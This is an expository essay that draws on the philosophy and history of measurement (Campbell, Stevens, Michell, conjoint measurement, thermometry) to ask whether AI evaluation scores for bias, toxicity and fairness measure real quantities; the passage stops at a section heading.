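# Measuring social constructs in AI systems, and why it differs from physical measurement

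## What measurement is, and how a length gets its number

Measuring means assigning numbers to things so that the numbers carry information about some attribute, such as length or weight. The theory of measurement developed around physical attributes, but economists, psychologists and political scientists have long tried to extend it to nonphysical attributes such as utility, intelligence and ideology. People who build, buy and regulate artificial intelligence now also want to measure nonphysical attributes, such as how biased, fair or harmful a chatbot is, and they use the results to choose between systems.

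Two careful people can measure a rod with different tapes and agree to within a millimetre or so. There is no single procedure like this for measuring how biased a chatbot is. There are several, and they can give different results. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) tried two of them. The first used Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire about policy proposals that politicians fill in before elections. Barmettler gave it to 66 language models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. The models agreed most with the parties of the left and least with the party furthest to the right, much as earlier studies had found. Barmettler then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referenda and asked them to vote. This time, most of the models agreed best with parties of the centre. Across the eight models tested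 both ways, the correlation between a party's left-to-right position and a model's agreement with it averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referenda.

If two tape measures disagreed like this, it would be sensible to get a third and throw one away. Starting with rods and no tape helps explain why that works for tapes and is so much harder for chatbots.

### Building a scale of length

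We can compare two straight, rigid rods by laying them side by side with one pair of ends flush and checking whether either one sticks out at the other end. Comparing rods this way puts them in order. We can also lay two rods end to end in a straight line to make a longer rod, which we can compare with others in the same way. Measurement theorists call this joining concatenation.

Luce and Suppes (1974), in *Theory of Measurement*, list the conditions that comparing and joining rods must satisfy before numbers can represent the rods. Every pair of rods must be comparable, and the comparison must be transitive, meaning that if a is at least as long as b, and b is at least as long as c, then a is at least as long as c. The result of joining rods must not depend on their order or grouping. Joining the same rod to both a and b must not change how a and b compare. Enough copies of any rod, joined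 together, must be at least as long as any other rod. These are claims about rods that could have turned out false.

When they hold, one can prove that there is a way of giving each rod a number φ such that

a is at least as long as b if and only if φ(a) ≥ φ(b), and

φ(a ∘ b) = φ(a) + φ(b),

where a ∘ b stands for the two rods joined. The plus sign in the second line belongs to arithmetic. The small circle stands for something a person does on a workbench. Addition of lengths means something because the arithmetic mirrors the joining.

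The proof also gives a procedure for measuring length. We choose an object as the unit, such as a foot rule, and make copies of it. To measure a wooden wall stud, we lay the copies end to end beside it. If the stud reaches past seven copies but not eight, its length is between 7 and 8 feet. For a finer answer, we lay ten equal studs end to end. If the row reaches past 76 rules but not 77, each stud is between 7.6 and 7.7 feet long. A hundred studs would give the next decimal place. In general, if n studs reach past m rules but not m + 1, the length in feet is the limit of m/n as n grows. Carpenters can skip this procedure because the maker of their tape measure has already copied the unit along it. The only free choice is the unit, and changing it multiplies every length by the same constant.

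Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Norman Campbell stated two laws of measurement, which Reese (1943) sets out in *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement*. The first is that experiment must show that things can be ordered by the attribute. The second is that some physical operation on the things must behave like addition. Reese's example of an attribute that falls short is the hardness of minerals. Friedrich Mohs ranked ten minerals from 1 to 10 by which could scratch which. Scratching gives a rough order but doesn't show how much harder one mineral is than another. When later researchers measured hardness in other ways, such as by the work needed to grind a mineral down, the gap between 9 and 10 on Mohs's scale turned out larger than the whole distance from 1 to 9. The order itself is also flawed, because some pairs of minerals cannot scratch each other yet differ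 in their power to scratch a third. "Equally hard" therefore does not behave as equality should, and Campbell concluded that hardness defined by scratching is not a magnitude. A league table that ranks chatbots by bias rests on the same kind of empirical claim, that the chatbots can be consistently ordered, and that claim could fail in the same way.

Campbell called a measurement fundamental when it does not depend on measuring anything else first. Length, weight and electrical resistance can all be measured this way. An equal-armed balance compares weights, and placing objects in the same pan combines them. Resistances are combined by connecting resistors in series. Derived measurement obtains an attribute's value from its relation to other attributes. Density is mass divided by volume, and a mercury thermometer measures temperature through the volume of the mercury. Temperatures do not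 add as weights do. A litre of water at 30 °C poured into another litre at 30 °C makes two litres at 30 °C. Whether a magnitude is fundamental or derived depends on the procedures available, so its classification can change. *Measurement in Science*, the survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that a derived magnitude becomes fundamental when someone discovers an operation that measures it directly.

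### Four kinds of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physicists and psychologists to consider whether sensations such as loudness can be measured, even though they can't be joined end to end as lengths can. Its 19 members were still divided when it reported in 1940. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens argued that they were disagreeing about the meaning of the word "measurement". He defined measurement in the broadest sense as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules", and thought the useful question was which kind of measurement one has.

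Stevens's test is how freely a scale's numbers can be changed without losing information. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) uses the modern term for such changes, "permissible transformations", and gives the example of inches and centimetres, which represent length equally well. The fewer transformations a scale permits, the more information its numbers carry. Each row of the table also requires everything in the rows above it.

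| Scale | What one must be able to establish | Permissible transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Whether two things are the same or different | Any one-to-one relabelling | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Which of two things has more | Any increasing function | Mohs hardness |
| Interval | Whether two differences are equal | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Degrees Celsius |
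| Ratio | Whether two ratios are equal | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | Length, mass, kelvins |

All four types of scale are used in AI evaluation. Sorting harmful replies into types uses a nominal scale. Grading each reply for toxicity from 1 to 4 uses an ordinal scale, since nobody has shown that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 3 to 4. Counting slurs gives a ratio scale for the number of slurs, but not necessarily for toxicity.

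The type of scale decides which calculations make sense. Suppose annotators grade three replies from model A for toxicity as 2, 2 and 4, and three from model B as 3, 3 and 3. B looks more toxic because its average is higher, 3 against 2.67. If we rename the top grade 10 instead of 4, the order of the grades stays the same, so nothing has changed on an ordinal scale. But A's average is now 4.67, and A looks more toxic. The medians are still 2 for A and 3 for B. *The hidden problem in Big Data* (Carpentras and Warncke, 2024) cites earlier work in which such order-preserving changes could reverse many published results. Stevens knew that psychologists routinely averaged ordinal scores. He thought this was strictly improper but saw no good in forbidding it, because it often led to fruitful results. AI evaluators also average ordinal scores, usually without acknowledging the problem.

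### What "twice as biased" could mean

An object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.63. In kelvins, which are counted from absolute zero, they are roughly 333 and 303, a ratio of 1.10. The zero of the Celsius scale is a convention, so the ratio of two Celsius temperatures depends partly on where that zero was set. Comparisons of temperature differences don't depend on the zero. The rise from 30 to 60 °C is twice the rise from 15 to 30 °C, and the same is true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 54 and 27 degrees.

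A close counterpart in AI is the Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (fixed sets of test items, each with a rule for scoring the answers) into one number. Epoch AI set the scale by giving two models round values, 130 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Subtracting 100 from every score would change these to 30 and 50, which keeps the gap the same but raises the ratio from 1.15 to 1.67. Epoch AI warns that an absolute value on the index means nothing by itself, but a gain of ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That equality is derived from a statistical model, whereas the equality of two lengths is established by laying rods together. When the index was launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task that models could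 complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, so progress that forms a straight line on the index forms an exponential curve when measured by task length.

If chatbot A scores 20 on a test of bias and chatbot B scores 10, it doesn't follow that A is twice as biased. For rods, "twice as long" got its meaning from joining rods together. Carpentras and Warncke observe that there is no way to combine two people's life satisfaction into one person who is twice as satisfied. Similarly, combining the answers of two equally biased chatbots produces a longer transcript, not a chatbot that is twice as biased. If the ratio of the scores means anything, its meaning has to come from something other than joining.

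The claim that chatbot A is twice as biased as chatbot B might come from a count. Suppose A produced 20 demeaning phrases in a thousand replies and B produced 10. A produced twice as many phrases, but to conclude that it is twice as biased, one must assume that every phrase counts equally, whether it calls a people vermin or is faintly condescending, and that a chatbot that produces no such phrases has no bias.

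The number might instead be a distance from the political centre. Barmettler placed the models on a map drawn from the answers of Swiss parliamentarians, with the average parliamentarian as the reference point. A model with twice the distance is twice as far only from the average member of one parliament in one year. Using another country's parliament would move the zero and change the ratios, as with Celsius. Asking the models where the centre lies does not solve the problem. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that models told to play a centrist answered much as they did with no instruction, yet their answers to the individual propositions of the Political Compass, a popular online test, put them in its libertarian-left quarter.

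A third possibility is to define neutrality without a centre. Stray (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, proposes that a reply on a controversial issue is neutral when it gets as much approval as possible from the opposing groups and gets it evenly. A trial of the idea collected 208,152 evaluations from 7,434 people. The gap in approval between the two sides has a meaningful zero, equal approval, so a gap of 20 percentage points is twice a gap of 10. But the definition also requires as much approval as possible, so a reply that both sides detest equally is not neutral in Stray's sense, even though its gap is zero.

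"Twice as biased" can therefore have a definite meaning once somebody has chosen what to count or compare. It then means twice as much of whatever they chose. A different choice might change the ratio between the chatbots, or even their order.

### Words for what nobody can observe

The social sciences have a vocabulary for attributes like these. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought much of it into the study of computer systems, and they introduce it by comparing a person's height with their socioeconomic status. We can measure height with a ruler, but we have to infer socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, from things such as income, wealth, education and occupation.

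A construct is an abstract attribute that people infer from observations rather than observe directly, such as the toxicity of a chatbot's replies. A social construct is a construct whose meaning depends on shared human practices, norms or judgements. The fairness of a hiring program is a social construct, since two people may agree on every fact about whom the program turned down and still disagree about whether it was fair. An indicator is a variable that records an observable sign of the construct. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) suggests indicators for text that demeans social groups, including the number of times a reply equates a group with an animal. The measurement instrument is everything that turns replies into scores, such as guidelines for human counters or a classifier that does the counting, together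 with the rule for adding up the counts.

A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for the construct of interest. In the best-known case in this field, American hospitals used prediction models to identify the patients with the greatest need for extra care. Many of the models predicted cost instead, because it is easier to measure than need. But patients with less access to care have smaller bills for the same illness. Jacobs and Wallach recount how Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, a smaller share than one would expect given the country's racial disparities in health. The model may have been excellent at predicting cost, but it was a mistake to treat its predictions as a measure of need.

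Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a statistical model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test results, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. Barmettler asked chatbots the same referendum questions in Switzerland's four national languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave consistent answers 98% of the time. A model from the French company Mistral did so 50% of the time, which is poor for questions with two possible answers.

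Validity is the degree to which evidence, which can be of several kinds, supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct. Because validity depends on the interpretation, the same questionnaire can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Smartvote may be a good record of the opinions a chatbot states, but it was a poor guide to how the chatbot would vote in Barmettler's comparison, where all eight models shifted in the same direction between the questionnaire and the referenda. Barmettler also found no significant correlation between a model's place on the questionnaire and the direction of its votes, but with only eight models, the test was unlikely to detect one. Reliability and validity also matter when the instrument is itself an AI system. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines both for LLM judges, which are language models that score the output of other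 models.

A bathroom scale shows how far reliability and validity can come apart. Jacobs and Wallach write a single measurement of height as the true height plus an error,

ĥₙ = h + εₙ,

and if the errors average out to zero, the mean of many measurements closes in on h. Now take a scale that always reads 3 kg too high. Each reading is w + 3 + εₙ, where w is the true weight. Someone who weighs 70 kg steps on it and sees 73.0, then 72.9, then 73.1. The readings agree beautifully, and their mean closes in on 73. Further weighings only make the owner more certain of a wrong number.

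If a scale adds a constant to every reading, anyone who loses 2 kg will still see the reading fall by 2 kg, because adding a constant does not affect differences on an interval scale. But the weight itself and any ratio of weights will be wrong. It would be worse if the error varied from person to person. Jacobs and Wallach mention the heights that people give on dating websites. Men exaggerate more often than women, and by more, so even the comparison between the groups is wrong. Cost as a stand-in for medical need has this more harmful kind of error.

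If the bathroom scale reads 23 kg with a 20 kg standard weight on it, its owner can turn the dial back by 3 kg. Researchers have no chatbot with a known amount of bias to check a bias test against, and they draw different conclusions from that. Some, in the tradition of Campbell, hold that an attribute must have the structure of a quantity before numbers can measure it, and that nobody has shown this for constructs such as bias. Others reply that physical measurement is indirect too, and that temperature also had no trustworthy standard when people began to measure it. Wallach and colleagues treat the evaluation of AI as a social science task, in which researchers first define the concept, then tie it to things they can observe, and then gather evidence that the scores measure it. A fourth view is that a score can be useful for prediction or for choosing between systems even if it isn't tied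 to a defined construct.

These views differ on whether a social construct comes in amounts at all, and on what could show that a score is wrong when there is no true value to compare it with. They also differ on whether two tests with the same name measure the same thing, whose definition of a disputed word should count, and what happens to a measure once developers start working to improve their scores on it.

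## The view that social constructs may not be quantities at all

Psychologists argued about whether loudness is a quantity long before AI systems existed. In 1860 Gustav Fechner, who founded the experimental study of sensation, proposed a way to measure the strength of a sensation. He took the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can notice, assumed that every such step adds the same amount of sensation, and counted the steps. Johannes von Kries objected in 1882 that sensations cannot be added together, so calling one ten times as intense as another is meaningless.

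*Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (Michell, 1997) describes an experiment to test whether differences in loudness add together as amounts do. A listener might judge tone 2 to be as far above tone 1 in loudness as tone 5 is above tone 4, and tone 3 to be as far above tone 2 as tone 6 is above tone 5. If these steps are amounts that add together, the listener must also judge tone 3 to be as far above tone 1 as tone 6 is above tone 4. Distances along a ruler always behave this way, but judgements of loudness might not, and the only way to find out is to ask listeners. Fechner saw no need to ask, because he thought it true by definition that two equal steps make a step twice as large.

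### The Ferguson Committee and Stevens's answer

The British Association's 1932 committee on sensation, known as the Ferguson Committee, argued over one example for its final report, the sone scale of loudness. Stevens and a colleague had built the scale by asking listeners to judge the ratio between the loudness of two tones. After six years one member complained that his colleagues "came out by that same door as they went in", and the committee asked for another year. Members still disagreed in the final report of 1940, where one held that any law connecting the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus was meaningless until someone defined what it means to add sensations.

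Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, reduce Norman Campbell's case against psychological measurement to three claims: that measurement needs a structure that experiments can confirm or refute, that the only known structure of this kind comes from joining things, as one joins rods end to end, and that psychology has no joining operation of its own. Playing two tones together adds their physical intensities, but these correspond poorly to how loud people find the tones. Campbell also ruled out derived measurement, the kind used for density. According to *Measurement in Science*, he thought that none of the regularities psychologists had found were universal enough to count as laws.

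Another critic, Guild, complained that calling the psychologists' methods measurement "merely debases the coinage of verbal intercourse". But according to Reese, some committee members, perhaps all, conceded in the final report that new facts might change their minds, though no experimental method then in general use could supply those facts.

Campbell had asked why psychologists did not accept the obvious conclusion about loudness. According to *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, Stevens remarked that Campbell might as well have asked why the psychologist does not "give up and go quietly off to limbo". Stevens instead defined measurement broadly as assigning numerals by rule, and treated addition as only one of several relations that numbers can represent. He had a good argument for treating addition this way, which was that with three suitably built balances, one could make a set of standard weights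 without ever putting two weights in the same pan.

The other half of his answer is harder to defend. Stevens was an operationist, so he took a concept to mean no more than the operations by which people apply it. On this view, "half as loud" means only that a listener reports one tone as half as loud as another. The sone scale is then a ratio scale because listeners judged ratios, and no experiment could show otherwise. In 1959 Stevens widened his definition of measurement to cover "any rule". Shalizi, in *Measurement in Psychology*, notes that social security numbers then count as measurements of people. Stevens had granted in 1946 that many people would find it absurd to call such numbering measurement.

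Psychologists adopted the definition anyway. Michell found 44 books that defined measurement in the psychology library of a European university, published between the early 1950s and the early 1990s. Thirty-nine defined it as assigning one thing to another according to some rule or standard. None gave a definition close to the one physicists use, in which measuring something means estimating its ratio to a unit of the same attribute. Michell (2009), in *A definition made to measure*, names Reese as almost the only psychologist of that generation who tried to answer the critics with experiments.

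Under Stevens's definition, someone who grades a chatbot's replies for toxicity from 1 to 4 by a written rule is measuring toxicity, even if they never ask whether it is a quantity.

### Michell's argument

Michell's case begins with the difference between order and quantity. If four rods, a, b, c and d, are ordered from longest to shortest, their order alone doesn't determine whether the ratio of a to b is greater than the ratio of c to d. If the lengths are 9, 4, 2 and 1, the ratios are 2.25 and 2, so the first is greater. If the lengths are 7, 4, 2 and 1, the ratios are 1.75 and 2, so the second is greater. The answer depends on how the lengths add up, and an attribute could have an order without having any such additive structure. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, shows that order settles only half of all such comparisons between ratios.

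The claim that an attribute is a quantity is therefore an empirical hypothesis and may be false. Michell distinguishes the scientific task of testing this hypothesis from the instrumental task of devising ways to produce numbers, and argues that the scientific task comes first. He says that psychometricians, who build and analyse psychological tests, went straight to the instrumental task. He calls their field pathological because they accept the hypothesis without evidence and hide this from themselves. He attributes this to the prestige of measurement and the desire for research money. That explanation is a historical conjecture, but his logical point doesn't depend on it. He would withdraw the charge if psychometricians openly said that they were assuming for now that the attributes are quantities and that someone should test the assumption.

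Psychometricians do have a reply, which is that they check their statistical models against data. The simplest of these models is due to the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each person an ability θ and each test item a difficulty β, and sets the probability of a correct answer at

P(correct) = e^(θ − β) / (1 + e^(θ − β)).

A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two more units raise it to 88%. The formula subtracts difficulty from ability, so it treats both as quantities. Borsboom and Mellenbergh argued in 2004 that testing the model's fit therefore also tests that assumption. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index comes from a related model.

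Michell has two answers. The first is that people who build tests start with a pool of items and throw out those that fit the model badly. With enough effort, they can find items to fit almost any model, so a good fit obtained this way is weak evidence about the ability itself.

In the Rasch model, the distances between people come from how often they slip up. If one could remove every distraction and lucky guess, people would answer correctly every item up to their level and none beyond it. The results would then show only the order of people and items, so better observation would have removed the information about distance. Michell compares this to an astronomer who sees planets around a star through a haze and finds them gone when the haze clears.

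This second answer is not conclusive. If chance is part of how people think, then how often they slip is information about them, and using it is not odd. But Michell is right that the model can't show where the slips come from. In chatbots, the role of chance can be partly adjusted, because a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. If the distances between chatbots changed with that setting, it would be hard to argue that they reflected ability alone.

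The psychometrician Susan Embretson offers a more modest defence. She concedes that most psychological attributes have no natural metric, but observes that when the Rasch model fits, equal intervals on its scale correspond to equal changes in the log odds of solving an item. This gives the unit a definite meaning, though that meaning concerns success on a certain set of items. Michell replies that usefulness is no reason to believe an empirical claim.

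Most of all, he wants a theory. Psychologists can often explain why one problem is harder than another, but not what would make it require exactly twice the ability. The same goes for bias. Most people could explain why calling a people vermin is worse than making a condescending remark about them, but it is much less clear what could make it three times as bad, or what we would learn from finding out that it was.

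### Instruments made of words

A mercury thermometer works because mercury expands when it warms, and its maker can check the marks against the freezing and boiling points of water. Uher (2025), in *Statistics is not measurement*, argues that language-based tests have no equivalent of either the physical mechanism or the check. In her account, measurement requires a traceable connection between the thing studied and the number recorded. Researchers must establish which observable signs stand for which values of the attribute, and they must calibrate the instrument. Statistics begins only once the numbers exist, and a formula processes the numerals 1, 2 and 3 in the same way whether they stand for genders, shoe sizes or the number of rings someone is wearing.

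Uher gives the example of a common type of questionnaire that scores "strongly disagree" as 1, "disagree" as 2, "neither" as 3 and "agree" as 4. A person who ticks "neither" may have no opinion, or may think the statement doesn't apply. It is hard to see why either should count as more of anything than strong disagreement. Uher concludes that people treat the options as different in kind, without an order. That seems too strong for the options at the ends, since someone who strongly agrees presumably agrees more than someone who just agrees. But it is a fair criticism of the middle option and of any average that includes it.

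The criticism also applies to AI, where evaluators give chatbots political questionnaires of this form and ask LLM judges to grade replies from 1 to 5. The meaning of a 4 depends on how the judge interprets its instructions, and there is no fixed reference point to check it against, as the freezing point of water provides for a thermometer. Uher accepts that such numbers may predict things well, but she objects to inferring from them how much of an attribute someone has. She would rather study what people say in their own words, which AI has made easier to analyse on a large scale.

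### Concepts with no common core

Michell leaves open whether psychological attributes are quantities, but there is a case that some social concepts are not quantities at all. In *A Theory of Measurement*, Cartwright and Bradburn distinguish concepts that refer to a definite feature from concepts that cover many loosely related ones. They call the second kind Ballung concepts, using a German word for a congested urban area without clear edges, which they borrow from the philosopher Otto Neurath. Examples include poverty, disability and social exclusion. The people or countries to which such a concept applies resemble one another in various ways, as members of a family do, but they need not all share a single feature.

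A concept can be social without being loose. Whether a woman is a stepmother depends entirely on social relations, yet the answer is usually definite. Similarly, the number of loan applicants a program turned down is definite, even though the program's fairness may not be.

Cartwright and Bradburn think a single scale with equal intervals is the wrong way to represent a loose concept. They recommend a table of indicators, like the one advisers proposed for social exclusion in the European Union. It has a short list of leading indicators for the whole union, a longer list for completeness, and a third list that each country can adapt to its circumstances. One country ranks above another if it does better on every indicator, and perhaps if it does much better on most of them. When the results are mixed, there may be no fact about which country has more social exclusion. A more precise instrument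 would not help, because the concept itself does not settle the ranking.

People who want a ranking usually take a weighted average of the indicators. Cartwright and Bradburn describe how America's National Research Council tried this with doctoral programmes. It asked a large sample of academics about twenty objective characteristics of a good programme, and used their answers to weight the indicators. The ratings clashed with widely held opinions about many programmes, so the council added another measure that took reputation into account. A weighted average can be useful, but it defines a new concept, and whoever publishes it should justify the weights.

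Even simple counting involves assumptions. Suppose we measure freedom of choice by the number of options. A menu of three cakes then offers as much freedom as a menu of three ice creams, and the two must stay equal when we add the same new cake to both. Many people feel that they don't, because the new cake adds more variety to the ice cream menu. With physical length, the equality does hold, since joining the same rod to each of two equally long rods gives two equal lengths. It may well not hold for a count of demeaning phrases, because one insult can change the character of a polite conversation but make little difference to one already full of insults.

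### Additive structure without joining

Luce and Suppes agree with Campbell that numbers need an empirical basis, but they don't think joining is the only one. In 1964 Luce and the statistician John Tukey published an alternative called additive conjoint measurement. The economist Gérard Debreu had arrived at a version of it in 1960. The method applies when two factors together affect something we can rank. For example, the size of a reward and the delay before it arrives together affect how much a person wants it.

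The table applies the idea to a test, using invented results. Three groups of people answer three sets of questions, and each cell gives the share of correct answers. The numbers in brackets are explained below.

| | Hard questions (0) | Medium questions (5) | Easy questions (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak group (0) | 10% (0) | 40% (5) | 58% (8) |
| Middle group (4) | 30% (4) | 60% (9) | 80% (12) |
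| Strong group (6) | 55% (6) | 70% (11) | 90% (14) |

The method uses only the order of the percentages. Its first requirement, called independence, is that the groups come in the same order on every set of questions and the sets come in the same order for every group. Independence holds here, but it establishes only an order.

Double cancellation is the condition that goes beyond order. The weak group does better on medium questions (40%) than the middle group does on hard ones (30%), so moving from hard to medium questions helps more than moving from the weak group to the middle one. The middle group does better on easy questions (80%) than the strong group does on medium ones (70%), so moving from medium to easy questions helps more than moving from the middle group to the strong one. If these advantages are amounts that add up, moving from hard to easy questions must help more than moving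 from the weak group to the strong one. The weak group should then do better on easy questions than the strong group does on hard ones, and it does (58% to 55%).

If the weak group had scored 50% on the easy questions, every row and column would still be in order, but double cancellation would fail, and no amounts of ability and easiness could give sums in the same order as the percentages. Such amounts do exist for the actual percentages. The numbers in brackets are one example, and adding each group's number to the number for the questions gives sums in the right order. The data have therefore passed a test they could have failed, and the test did not require joining two people together.

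A table this small does not determine the amounts. Abilities of 0, 6 and 10 with easiness values of 0, 8 and 13 would fit it equally well. The step from weak to middle is twice the step from middle to strong in the first set, but only 1.5 times as large in the second. Luce and Suppes give further conditions under which the amounts form an interval scale. These conditions require finely graded factors and rule out infinitely large gaps.

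Conjoint measurement has succeeded as a theory. It explains how attributes such as density, which Campbell could treat only as derived, can be measured fundamentally, and economists can use it to build scales of utility from people's preferences. Psychologists have used it much less. Michell reports that it inspired only a relatively small number of experiments, and quotes several reasons from Norman Cliff's 1992 account of this failure: the mathematics was difficult, nobody had shown that the method produced striking empirical results, and it was hard to allow for error. For example, if each group in the table answered 100 questions of each type, whether the condition holds depends on a difference of three answers, which could easily be luck. Luce and another measurement theorist, Louis Narens, rejected Cliff's verdict.

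Double cancellation is also only the start of an infinite series of such conditions, of which a finite table can test only finitely many. The informative comparisons are between more able people on harder questions and less able people on easier ones, as in all three comparisons above. Michell wrote in 2008 that researchers had worked out the necessary tests only for double and triple cancellation. Luce and Suppes left ability testing out of their survey because, they said, nobody had supplied axioms for it.

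The method thus refutes Campbell's claim that measurement requires joining, but it can't show that any particular score measures a quantity until somebody runs the tests. AI evaluators can run them more easily than psychologists could, since a chatbot can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. To test a tendency to demean people, they could give several chatbots the same set of prompts, which invite insults more and more strongly, and record how often each chatbot responds with an insult. If the results passed the tests, they would support treating that one tendency as a quantity. They would give little support for treating fairness in general as one, because different indicators of fairness may rank the same chatbots differently.

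### What would be left of AI scores

If this view is right, counts can still be added and divided, but the results describe only the counts. A developer who halves the number of replies with slurs can't claim to have halved the chatbot's toxicity. Graded scores support even less arithmetic. Equal falls in an average toxicity grade would no longer mean equal improvements, so nobody could use them to rank developers by progress or interpret the slope of a trend line. Standard deviations would be meaningless for the same reason. An overall safety score that averages grades for toxicity, bias and privacy would be even harder to justify, because no common unit connects the three, and changing the weights may change which chatbot ranks first.

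Stevens allowed percentiles as well as medians for ordered grades, and the number of cases and the most common category for unordered categories. Ordered grades can often support a comparison of averages too. Suppose graders put 20% of chatbot A's replies at grade 2 or worse, 9% at grade 3 or worse, and 2% at grade 4, the worst. For chatbot B the figures are 10%, 4% and 1%. A is worse at every threshold, so it will have the higher average under any numbering that gives worse grades higher numbers. But if 3% of B's replies were at grade 4, some of these numberings would give A the higher average and others would give B the higher average, and the grades alone would give no basis for choosing between the numberings.

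The same reasoning works across indicators. If one chatbot does at least as well as another on every indicator in a table, and better on some, it ranks higher whatever the weights. Otherwise the evaluator can report where each does better and leave the two unranked. Some statistical models also put people and test items in order without assigning distances between them. Michell cites two proponents of these models, Sijtsma and Molenaar, who hold that order is enough for many uses of tests.

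An ordering would be enough for a hospital that only wants the safer of two chatbots. A hospital deciding whether the safer one is worth twice the price would need to know how much safer it is, which an ordering can't show. The hospital could still find out that one chatbot gives three fewer dangerous replies per thousand, and decide how much avoiding them is worth.

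## The view that physical measurement is indirect too

Thermometers once lacked the reliable reference points that Uher finds missing from questionnaires. The Royal Society in London appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, when the boiling points on the best ones still differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Air pressure explained part of the difference, but how the water boiled seemed to matter too. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out of it. The airless water did not boil until it reached 112.2 °C, and then it boiled explosively.

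*How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) retells this story from *Inventing Temperature* (2004), a history by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang. Chang concludes that people must manufacture good fixed points if nature doesn't supply them. Scientists learned that steam, at a standard pressure and in a suitable vessel, had a steadier temperature than the boiling water itself. They manufactured a fixed point by putting the thermometer in the steam, not by making up a boiling point.

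Philosophers who study such episodes claim that nobody measures temperature directly either, so being indirect can't be what is wrong with social measurement. They don't claim that we can measure fairness as well as temperature.

### Checking a thermometer without a thermometer

Given two good fixed points, we can mark 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling and divide the space between them into a hundred equal steps. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, reports that when a mercury thermometer marked this way reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26, so at most one of them can be right.

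For a thermometer, we want a liquid that expands evenly, so that equal rises in the column mean equal rises in temperature. To find one, we would have to plot the height of each liquid's column against the temperature, which requires a thermometer we already trust. The same difficulty arises whenever we infer a quantity X, which we can't observe, from a quantity Y, which we can. We need a law, X = f(Y), and to test it we need values of X as well as Y. Philosophers call this the problem of coordination. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, describes it as a circle: we need a reliable way to measure a quantity to test a theory about it, and we need such a theory to judge whether our way of measuring is reliable. Checking a bias test against a chatbot's true bias involves the same circle, because we would already need a reliable way to measure that bias.

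De Luc thought he could test thermometers by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. He reasoned that the temperature of the mixture must be exactly halfway between the two. On his scale water froze at 0 and boiled at 80, so an accurate thermometer should read 40. Mercury read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. De Luc declared that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his method assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms. René-Just Haüy argued in 1803 that such mixtures were cooler than De Luc had calculated, and John Dalton argued in 1808 that they were warmer, each relying on a theory of heat. Measuring the heat that water needs for each degree might have settled the matter, but that would have required a thermometer already known to be accurate.

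The physicist Ernst Mach concluded in 1896 that no fact determines which fluid expands most evenly with temperature, because "equal steps of temperature" has no definite meaning until people choose a standard fluid. Tal objects that this makes the choice look like mere convenience, even though scientists chose air after detailed experiments.

### Regnault's test

The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault carried out the experiments and published them in 1847. He tested whether thermometers of the same type at least agreed with one another when he varied something that should make no difference, without trying to establish which thermometer was correct. For mercury thermometers, he varied the glass. The table shows some of his readings in degrees Celsius.

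| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

At the top of the range, the two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees. An air thermometer measures temperature through the pressure of trapped air, so Regnault varied the air's density by starting one instrument at about three quarters of the pressure in the other. At the highest temperature he tried, the two air thermometers read 339.68 and 339.39 degrees.

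This test needs far less theory than De Luc's method of mixtures, but it assumes that a real property has only one value in any given situation. Chang calls this the principle of single value. Neither logic nor experience can prove the principle, but we would hardly accept something that violated it as a physical quantity.

Regnault's method was still partly circular, because he used mercury thermometers, the kind he was discrediting, to measure the temperature of the air in the thin tubes of his air thermometer. This caused little error, because the tubes held little air and mercury was accurate enough at the temperatures involved. He also did not prove that the air thermometer gave the correct temperature. A thermometer filled with a sulphurous gas read almost three degrees below it near 320 °C. The NYU notes point out that the test would have been inconclusive if several types of thermometer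 had each agreed internally but differed from one another.

Evaluators of AI can easily run tests like Regnault's. Barmettler in effect ran one by putting the same referendum questions to chatbots in four languages, since the language, like a thermometer's glass, ought to make no difference. Political tests could also be inconclusive, if a questionnaire and a set of referenda each gave perfectly repeatable results but disagreed with each other.

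### How theory and instruments corrected each other

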